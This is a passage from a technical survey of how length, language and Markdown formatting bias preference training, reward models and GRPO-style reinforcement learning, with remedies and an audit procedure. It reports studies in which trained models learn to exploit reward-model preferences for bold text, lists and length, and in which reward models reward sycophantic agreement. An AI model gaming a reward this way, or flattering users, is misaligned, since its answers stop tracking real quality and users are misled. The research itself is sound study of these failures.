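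Researchers disagree about how neutral bytes are. *MUTANT* (2025), a recipe for multilingual tokenizers, treats bytes per token as a language-agnostic measure of efficiency. In *TokEval*, a set of tests for tokenizers, Meister (2026) warns that bytes penalize scripts with longer encodings and recommends counting lines in parallel texts, whose lines have the same content in every language. The choice of unit can change the result. When the unit was lines, tokenizers that treated languages less equally were associated with better text prediction across more than 200 languages, with a correlation of −0.58 between inequality and prediction error. With bytes, the correlation was +0.38 and not significant. The byte-based analysis also used non-parallel texts. Meister considers the line-based result more representative.

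Bits per byte, the total negative log-probability in bits divided by the number of bytes, is still a good way to compare models with different tokenizers on the same text. Meister uses it this way, as do Pant and colleagues. It doesn't put different languages on a common scale, so Meister gives each language its own baseline in the statistical analysis.

Preference training could use a similar adjustment within each language. Subtracting a language's average score would do nothing for a pair in one language, since the same number comes off both answers. Dividing by the typical size of the gap does change the margin:

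$$m = \frac{\beta}{s_\ell}\left(\frac{S_w}{n_w} - \frac{S_l}{n_l}\right) - \gamma,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the gaps in averages among pairs in language $\ell$, measured before training. If $s_\ell$ is 0.3 in English and 0.1 in the other language, the original pairs both have an adjusted gap of 1. The method works whether or not total gaps grow with the token count, because it measures their size instead of assuming it.

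The adjustment also has drawbacks. Each language needs enough pairs for a reliable estimate, and if a language's answers really are closer in quality, the adjustment will exaggerate small differences. Answers that mix languages have no obvious $s_\ell$. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem when they corrected reward-model scores by language. Separate offsets reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. But when they put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, so the lower English threshold applied and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

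A simpler option is to multiply the difference in averages by the mean token count of the two answers, as the version of SamPO without randomness does. In the worked example, this gives 100 × 0.3 = 30 in English and 300 × 0.1 = 30 in the other language. This scaling still corrects for unequal lengths within a pair, and it removes the imbalance between languages when total gaps are equal. When total gaps grow with the token count, it favors languages that use more tokens, as a plain sum does.

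## Formatting: lists, bold text and emojis

Most chat models format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses two asterisks on each side of a word for bold and a hyphen at the start of a line for a list item. These marks use up tokens. For *RM-Bench*, a test of reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown from detailed answers without changing the content. The average correct chat answer shrank from 423 tokens to 351, and the average math answer from 720 to 500. Safety answers shrank from 385 to 172, so the rewriting probably removed some content as well as the Markdown.

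Preference training can favor markup because the labels are biased toward it. It can also favor markup because of how responses are scored, since markup tokens are often easy to predict and so change a response's average log-probability per token.

### How judges treat markup

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They first counted these patterns in four preference datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, people tended to choose answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's choices favored these three patterns more strongly, and also favored emojis and links, which people's choices did not. These counts can't isolate the effect of markup, because the chosen answers were also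 longer. In the Arena data, they had 192 words, against 160 for the rejected answers.

The researchers therefore built matched pairs by taking answers that contained a pattern and removing only the pattern. This gave 200 pairs for each pattern except length. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half. A judge unaffected by the pattern would score about 50%.

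| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
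| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

All six favored bold text, but their preferences on emojis varied widely. (GPT-4 Turbo's detailed win and tie counts imply 71% for lists, not 75.8%.) OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, including one toward length. It favors bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but favors lists more strongly.

Markup can also reverse a judgment about content. In one example, GPT-4 ranked two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem and put the slightly more rigorous one first. When the researchers bolded the headings and labels in the other solution, GPT-4 ranked that one first instead.

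### From a few biased pairs to a trained model

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data a reward model needs to learn such a preference. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those that contained bold text or lists, and added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version was always marked as preferred.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
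|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At 0.7%, there are at most about 500 biased pairs. They have so much influence partly because the other pairs no longer contain the pattern, so none contradict it, and the two answers in each added pair differ only in that pattern. In ordinary data, the signal is noisier but much more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular reward-model dataset and found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

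Best-of-n sampling can exploit these preferences without further training. A language model writes several answers, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a reward model biased toward bold text and lists. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

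Training had a larger effect. The researchers used the same biased reward model to label answers from a Llama 3 model that rarely wrote in bold. They compared offline DPO, which labels all the answers once, with iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the updated model in each of three rounds, and with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm.

| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
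|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO trains on fresh answers, which lets the model keep finding formats that the reward model scores highly. After one round on a third of the prompts, it had already produced about as much bias as offline DPO did with all of them. AlpacaEval 2 doesn't correct these win rates for markup, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's formatting preferences.

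A model can learn to use bold text often without deliberate bias. Another group trained the same starting model with iterative DPO, using a reward model built from a larger, ordinary preference dataset. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the table.

### Other tests of reward models

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognize a better answer when the style favors the worse one. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons. In the three Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style; in the three Normal ones, the styles match; and in the three Hard ones, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that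 a reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Only one Hard comparison isolates the effect of Markdown, because in the other two the incorrect answer is more detailed.

One of the best reward models of 2024 was right in only 46.6% of Hard comparisons. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested six reward models, four of them from 2024, and found an average accuracy of 88.1% on Easy comparisons, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard.

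In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 Arena pairs in which people had preferred one answer to another that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much Markdown. On average, the models agreed with people in 32.8% of these pairs. This figure overstates the bias because the set leaves out every pair in which people chose the longer answer. Even a reward model that had correctly learned people's average preference would score below 50% on such a set.

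Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, for biases other than markup. Several had persisted:

- **Length.** An older model ranked a correct math answer above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. The newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, probably because its developers had tried to train out a preference for length.
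- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.
- **Sycophancy.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored agreeing in 24 to 63% of cases, even on questions that they otherwise got right.

The study also found two previously undocumented biases in reward models. Rewards depended on where the correct option appeared in a list of choices and on how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

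The correction in *One Bias After Another* works on a reward model's last hidden state $h$, the vector of numbers that its final layer converts into a reward. To correct for length, the researchers average the hidden states for wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

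$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The final layer can no longer use anything that varies along $p$. This change raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on wordy answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. Correcting for length, hedging and position together only lowered the five models' average on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction failed for sycophancy, where the same direction also carries useful information. On math questions, it made the Allen Institute model agree with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and with helpful ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can capture the preference for particular models' writing either. They didn't test markup, so their results don't show which of these cases markup resembles.

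### Markup in the score

Suppose a plain answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −60. Formatting it without changing the words adds 10 markup tokens that average −0.1, or a probability of about 90% each. The total falls slightly to −61, but the average rises to −61/50 = −1.22.

An added token raises the average log-probability whenever its own log-probability is above the current average. The first list marker may be hard to predict, but later ones are easy once the list has begun. If the first of the 10 added tokens has a log-probability of −3 and the other nine have −0.1 each, the average still rises from −1.5 to −1.28. It would fall only if the 10 log-probabilities totaled less than −15. This example assumes that the words keep their probabilities, but in a real model, markup also changes the predictions for the text that follows.

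Scores that use a reference model behave differently. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each of the 40 text tokens by 0.1 and left the markup tokens unchanged.

| Score | Plain (40 tokens) | With markup (50 tokens) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −60 | −61 | Plain |
| Averaged log-probability (SimPO) | −1.5 | −1.22 | With markup |
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | +4.0 | +4.0 | Tie |
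| Averaged log-ratio (LN-DPO) | +0.10 | +0.08 | Plain |

Only SimPO's score favors the markup, but training with SimPO may not. With $\beta$ at 2 and a target margin of 1, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.61 if the formatted answer was chosen and 0.83 if it was rejected, because SimPO gives more weight to pairs that its score ranks wrongly. If raters chose each version equally often, the first training steps would therefore favor the unformatted version. The formatted answer's higher average gives it a direct advantage when a developer uses that average to select or rank answers, but not when the average is part of a training loss.

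DPO can raise the log-probability of a predictable token only slightly. A token with a log-probability of −0.1 under the reference model can gain at most 0.1, so the 10 markup tokens can add at most 1 to the summed log-ratio, but they can lower it by far more. This fits the finding by Im and colleagues, described earlier, that newlines made up 19% of the tokens whose probability fell most sharply in one DPO-trained model.

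Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experimental test. They also scored their matched pairs with Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, using its summed log-ratio. The formatted version scored higher in 37.5% of pairs for bold text and 26.5% for emojis, so extra markup tokens more often lowered the score. Exclamation marks raised it in 72% of pairs. The preference labels don't easily explain this increase, because exclamation marks were slightly less common in the chosen answers in Zephyr's training data (22.5%) than in the rejected ones (24.0%). The result for lists is unclear because the paper gives both 50% and 82%.

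These results show that more markup tokens don't always mean a higher DPO score. They don't separate the effect of the scoring arithmetic from what Zephyr learned from its labels, and they don't test averaging. Masking frequent tokens, as described earlier, removes bold markers and newlines from the score, and a later section covers the Markdown results for BA-DPO. But no experiment here compares how much markup models produce after training on the same labels with summed and with averaged scores. The evidence that markup spreads through the labels is much stronger than the evidence that it spreads through the arithmetic.

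### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to delete pairs that contain markup. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward model that has two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. The two outputs are trained together to predict the labels, and a penalty discourages the quality output from varying with the amount of markup. After training, developers use only the quality output. The table shows the preference for formatted versions of matched pairs, followed by accuracy on RewardBench.

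| Method | Bold | List | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both methods removed the bias, but deletion discarded 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy in every category. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) likewise reports that deletion hurt accuracy and that a different training method also brought the preferences close to 50%.

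Adding reformatted pairs avoids losing data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), labelled the exaggerated version as rejected, and trained reward models further on these pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores changed little.

Other methods edit a finished reward model. SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It compares 500 answers with and without Markdown, finds the 10 features that respond most consistently to the markup, and sets them to zero. Across the six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0.

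Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text states. For one model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard, so the bias had reversed. They conclude that sparse features are necessary, but this method subtracts the same vector from every answer, including those without markup. The projection that Fein and colleagues use removes a direction only to the extent that it is present in each answer, and it caused no similar drop in accuracy for the biases they tested.

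BiasReducer edits only the reward model's final layer. It prepares a separate correction for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting and emoji use, and limits the strength of each so that accuracy on ordinary pairs stays nearly the same. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections for the attributes that most affect the rewards. Liu, Miao and colleagues compared it with two ways of retraining the reward models on altered pairs.

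| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena pairs where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5% | 32.8% |
| Retraining, general augmentation | 56.8% | 37.6% |
| Retraining, attribute rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% |
| Editing the final layer | 60.8% | 50.8% |

Editing did best on both tests, but both contain only pairs in which the less elaborate answer is better, so a correction that went too far would also do well. The researchers then used the original and edited versions of one reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original version and to only 285 with the edited one, and a separate judge rated the shorter answers slightly better. The researchers didn't report how much markup the trained models used.

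Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) found that a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth also proved that scores on a fixed test set can be identical whether a correction has worked, overshot or shifted the problem to another feature. So although tests like RM-Bench can reveal a style bias in a reward model, developers also need to examine the answers of models trained with it.

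Measuring markup also takes some care. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts double asterisks to detect bold text. That works for prose, but in Python a double asterisk means "to the power of", so code can be miscounted as bold text.

### Why some preference for structure should remain

Lists and headings often help readers, so a reward model that gave them no weight would misjudge some answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of answers that differed mainly in structure. The preference models they tested favored the structured version 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters in about 15% of cases, the lowest rate of the five features. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement rate was above 50%.

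If both figures apply to the same models, people preferred the structured version at least 74% of the time. A reward model corrected to 50% would then differ from their choices in at least 24% of cases, more than before the correction. Zhang and colleagues' 50% target is therefore questionable for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare each model's preference with the human rate, but their remedy always labels the more structured answer as rejected, which could push a reward model below that rate. Their human sample was also small, with 100 short questions per feature.

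SteerRM's results point to a similar drawback. When Sun and colleagues identified Markdown features in one reward model and removed them from another, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Both answers in a Normal comparison have the same style, so removing an unfair advantage can't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that the second model used these features to judge clarity and structure.

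How useful markup is depends on the question. In an example from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a user asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the US. The better answer is a short paragraph about an apprenticeship and a licensing exam. The worse one has numbered lists with sub-points and suggests an electrical engineering degree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is only to name the category of a news headline. The preferred answer was "Arts & Culture" in bold, and the rejected one was the same words in plain text.

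A single correction for all prompts can't distinguish these cases from instructions with many steps, where a list helps. Developers could instead collect human choices on matched pairs for each type of prompt and adjust the reward model toward the rates at which people chose each format. They would still need to monitor the trained model's output, since optimization can lead the model to overuse lists even when the original preference for them was justified. Emojis are easier to handle because GPT-4 favored them and the human voters in Zhang and colleagues' data did not, so removing that preference should do readers little harm.

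## Averaging choices in online reinforcement learning

A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a single score, unlike DPO's implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. But training still has to turn that single score into changes in individual token probabilities. Developers choose how to combine the tokens' losses, and some choices make the update depend on the answer's length even when the score doesn't.

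### From one score to many tokens

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. One popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

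$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d},$$

where $\bar r$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. PPO needs an extra model to estimate what reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. Leaving out the safeguards against large steps, the update is

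$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\, A_i \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

where $n_i$ is the answer's token count and $w_i$ is the weight on each of its tokens. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard update from the expected reward and get a plain sum over tokens, with no division by length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, put three common methods into a single formula that differs only in the weights:

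- **GRPO** averages within each answer and then across answers, so $w_i = 1/(G\,n_i)$.
- **DAPO** (2025) pools all the tokens in the group, so $w_i = 1/\sum_j n_j$.
- **Dr. GRPO** (2025, short for "GRPO Done Right") divides by a constant $M$, such as the generation limit, so $w_i = 1/(G M)$. It also drops the standard deviation from the advantage.

Suppose a group has one good answer of 100 tokens and one bad answer of 400, with rewards of 1 and 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1. To isolate the effect of averaging, the table uses these advantages for all three methods. It sets $M$ to 1,000.

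| Method | Per token, good | Per token, bad | Whole answer, good | Whole answer, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.005 | −0.00125 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| DAPO | +0.002 | −0.002 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

GRPO gives the two answers equal total weight, so each token in the long bad answer gets a quarter of the weight of a token in the good one. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens equally, so the long answer gets four times the total weight of the good one.

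Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in scale, but that difference can matter between groups. If another prompt's answers have 200 and 800 tokens, DAPO's weight per token halves to 0.001, while Dr. GRPO's stays the same. Some software pools tokens over the whole batch, so all prompts share one divisor.

### Which rule favors length

Published advice on these rules is conflicting. Verma warns in a practitioner guide that pooling tokens can teach a model to ramble, and recommends averaging within each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, identifies averaging within each answer as a cause of long output.

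A standard identity settles the question. For any fixed function $f$ of an answer,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\big].$$

Multiplying each answer's summed gradient by $f(y)$ therefore trains the model to maximize the average of $f$. In GRPO the multiplier is proportional to $A/n$, so the model learns as if its reward were the advantage divided by the length. In Dr. GRPO the multiplier is proportional to $A/M$, which doesn't depend on length.

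| Answer | Effective reward, GRPO ($A/n$) | Effective reward, Dr. GRPO ($A/M$) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Good, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Bad, 400 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Bad, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |

GRPO thus favors short good answers over long good ones, and long bad answers over short bad ones. Once an answer is probably wrong, the model can reduce the penalty per token by writing more. Dr. GRPO creates neither incentive. DAPO creates weak versions of both, because it divides by the group's total token count, which includes the answer's own tokens. In a group of 16 answers with 400 tokens each, doubling the length of one answer halves its weight per token under GRPO but lowers it by only 6% under DAPO.

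Liu, Chen and colleagues are therefore right about the cause. Pooling gives every token in a long wrong answer the full penalty, while averaging within the answer spreads the penalty thinly across its tokens. Verma mistakenly attributes this thinning to pooling, but is right that a long answer has more total influence under pooling. That total has to grow with the number of tokens for the effective reward to be independent of length, so giving every answer equal influence makes the effective reward depend on length.

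GRPO's incentives to shorten good answers and lengthen bad ones can offset each other, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. They would cancel on average if good and bad answers had the same lengths and the model couldn't predict from a partial answer which kind it would be. The bias matters most when the model can predict this, for example after its solution runs into a contradiction.

### The evidence for Dr. GRPO

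Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers became longer as rewards rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five math benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was similar. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model also wrote longer answers under GRPO. Since Dr. GRPO changes both the length division and the advantage formula, these comparisons don't show how much each change contributed.

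A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the researchers' full recipe, including Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a difficult US math competition. That result shows the method can train a strong model, but it isn't a comparison of averaging rules.

*R²PO* (2026) gives token counts for GRPO on 100 grade-school math problems. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. This fits the algebra, but the growth could also occur because the problems a model still gets wrong as it improves are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to need longer answers.

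*RL in Name Only?* (2025) studies the question with a simpler method based on supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than models trained only on right ones, which supports the idea that wrong answers cause much of the growth in length.

The choice seems to have little effect on accuracy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared GRPO's averaging with DAPO's pooling on eight math benchmarks. Average accuracy was 35.9% with GRPO and 36.5% with DAPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42.8% and 42.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 51.8% and 51.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that its conclusions about training on right or wrong answers held when it replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO.

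Avoiding GRPO doesn't necessarily avoid the bias, so developers also need to check the code. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Some did so before GRPO existed. The researchers suspect that the habit came from pretraining code, where averaging only divides by a constant because text is packed into sequences of a fixed length.

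### Why averaging can still help

Long answers make updates noisier, because their summed gradients contain more random terms. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 answers to one math problem and found that the variance of an answer's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Giving long answers less weight reduces this noise. Under their assumptions, the noise relative to the size of the update is proportional to

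$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/n_i}} \;\text{ for GRPO}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i n_i}}{G} \;\text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO}.$$

For answers of 100 and 400 tokens, these come to 8.9 and 11.2, so pooling is about 25% noisier.

He and colleagues compared the averaging rules on two models and two tasks, using the same advantage formula throughout. Mean accuracy was 68.0% with GRPO's rule, 67.2% with DAPO's and 66.2% with Dr. GRPO's. Nearly all of the difference came from CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Answers on this task often exceeded the length limit. On math problems, the three rules were within a percentage point of each other.

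VL Norm, the rule He and colleagues propose, averaged 69.1%. It weights each answer's tokens in proportion to $1/n_i$, then rescales the weights to a fixed total. They call it unbiased, but their proof assumes that an answer's expected gradient doesn't depend on its length. That assumption fails because length is one of the things the model is learning. Within a group, VL Norm has the same relative weights as GRPO, so it creates the same length incentives.

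### The same division in GSPO

Trainers often use each batch of answers for several updates. They multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and they clip the update, which means that they stop it once this ratio has moved too far. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO, 2025) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

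$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/n_i}.$$

Differentiating $s_i$ produces a factor of $1/n_i$, so GSPO has the same length incentives as GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cancel this factor in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO) by multiplying each answer's loss by its length.

| Model | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO |
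|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 11.8% | 14.7% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 76.7% | 83.6% | 6,757 | 11,014 |

Removing the division made answers 51% and 63% longer here, but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Both results are possible because the division shortens good answers and lengthens bad ones, so the overall effect depends on which kind dominates the update.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that good answers dominate in GSPO. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens, and its limits allow larger increases in probability than decreases, so clipping removes more bad answers than good ones. However, the limits were close, at 0.0025 for increases and 0.0020 for decreases, so the difference between them may explain only part of the effect.

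The training problems also affect answer length. When the researchers trained a vision-language model with GSPO on one set of problems, its answers became steadily shorter, but they grew longer when harder math problems were added. LUSPO still scored higher on the mixed data, averaging 45.9% over six benchmarks compared with 43.6% for GSPO, so its advantage doesn't come only from preventing very short answers.

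### Balanced Aggregation

Pooling has a different drawback when bad answers are longer than good ones. In the two-answer example, the bad answer gets 80% of the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of good and bad answers separately, then weights each pool by its share of the answers. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are good and together have $N_+$ tokens, each of those tokens gets a weight of $k/(G N_+)$. The formula for bad answers is analogous.

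This gives the same weights as GRPO when there is only one good and one bad answer, but a group of four shows the difference. The table leaves out the advantages, which are +1 for the good answers and −1 for the bad ones.

| Answer | GRPO | DAPO | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 100 tokens | 0.00250 | 0.00063 | 0.00125 |
| Good, 300 tokens | 0.00083 | 0.00063 | 0.00125 |
| Bad, 400 tokens | 0.00063 | 0.00063 | 0.00042 |
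| Bad, 800 tokens | 0.00031 | 0.00063 | 0.00042 |

Balanced Aggregation gives the good and bad answers equal total weight, as GRPO does, without favoring the shorter of the two good answers. It works less well in lopsided groups, because if only one answer is good, its weight depends on its length, as in GRPO.

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two math datasets and tested them on six math and coding benchmarks. The following accuracies are averages over their four settings.

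| Rule | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| DAPO | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The rules were almost tied at their best checkpoints, but Balanced Aggregation lost less accuracy by the end of training and had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. This is modest evidence that it makes training more stable.

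According to Huang and colleagues, pooling works better when answer lengths vary widely but good and bad answers have similar average lengths, and GRPO's rule works better in the opposite case. This explanation rests on only two models, and their results don't fully fit it. On one dataset, pooling reached a higher peak accuracy with the model for which GRPO's rule should have worked better.

They also point out that the loss under pooling drifted far above zero. In the two-answer example, the pooled loss is 0.6 before the update, only because the bad answer is longer, while GRPO's loss is zero. The value of a loss doesn't determine its gradient, and the pooled gradient is close to the standard one. The drift therefore shows that the total weights are unbalanced, but it doesn't show that the update points in the wrong direction.

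### Rewards learned from preferences

Most of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but the weights depend only on advantages and token counts, so the same algebra applies when a reward model trained on preferences scores the answers. A "bad" answer is then one that scores below its group's average and so has a negative advantage, even if every answer in the group is excellent. GRPO penalizes longer bad answers less per token.

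Reward models can also be biased toward longer answers, and none of these averaging rules corrects that. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and a reward model. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 1,139 to 2,374. Both models' scores rose on that benchmark, but the smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

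Li and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to the reward model scoring longer answers higher. The GRPO formula in their paper sums over tokens without dividing by length, so if their code does the same, averaging within answers can't explain the growth. The PPO implementations above show that code doesn't always match the written formula.

Their remedy multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

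$$r_i' = r_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, n_i/\bar n},$$

where $\bar n$ is the group's average length. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The larger model's answers then averaged 1,178 tokens, and its Arena-Hard score was 92.8, compared with 90.6 under plain GRPO. The method needs positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would favor longer answers. Li and colleagues ensure this by passing the reward through a logistic function.

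Dividing by the standard deviation may also matter more with a learned reward. In GRPO, two answers with rewards of 2.00 and 2.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a wrong and a right answer would, even if the gap of 0.02 comes only from length. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.01 and +0.01.

GRPO's rule could also create a language preference. Suppose two equally good answers each have an advantage of +1, but one takes 100 tokens in English and the other takes 300 tokens in another language. Their effective rewards are 0.01 and 0.0033, so training favors English even though the reward model scored them equally. For two bad answers, the preference reverses. Dividing by a constant avoids both effects. None of these experiments tests this prediction. Researchers could test it by training on prompts that allow answers in either language and comparing GRPO's rule with a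 constant divisor.

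## Auditing a trained model

A developer whose model writes long or heavily formatted answers can't tell from the answers alone whether the labels or the score caused it. An audit checks whether training changed the model's preferences, and then whether the change disappears when the labels or the score changes. It has five steps:

1. Describe the preference pairs by length, language and markup.
2. Measure how often the model's score agrees with the labels, separately for pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one did.
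3. Score matched answers that differ only in padding, language or markup.
4. Retrain on the same pairs with another normalization.
5. Compare the model's outputs with the reference model's, in tokens and in characters.

### Describing the pairs

Simple counts are enough to measure most features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks. An audit also needs token counts and the language of each answer. The developer then calculates how often the answer with more of each feature wins.

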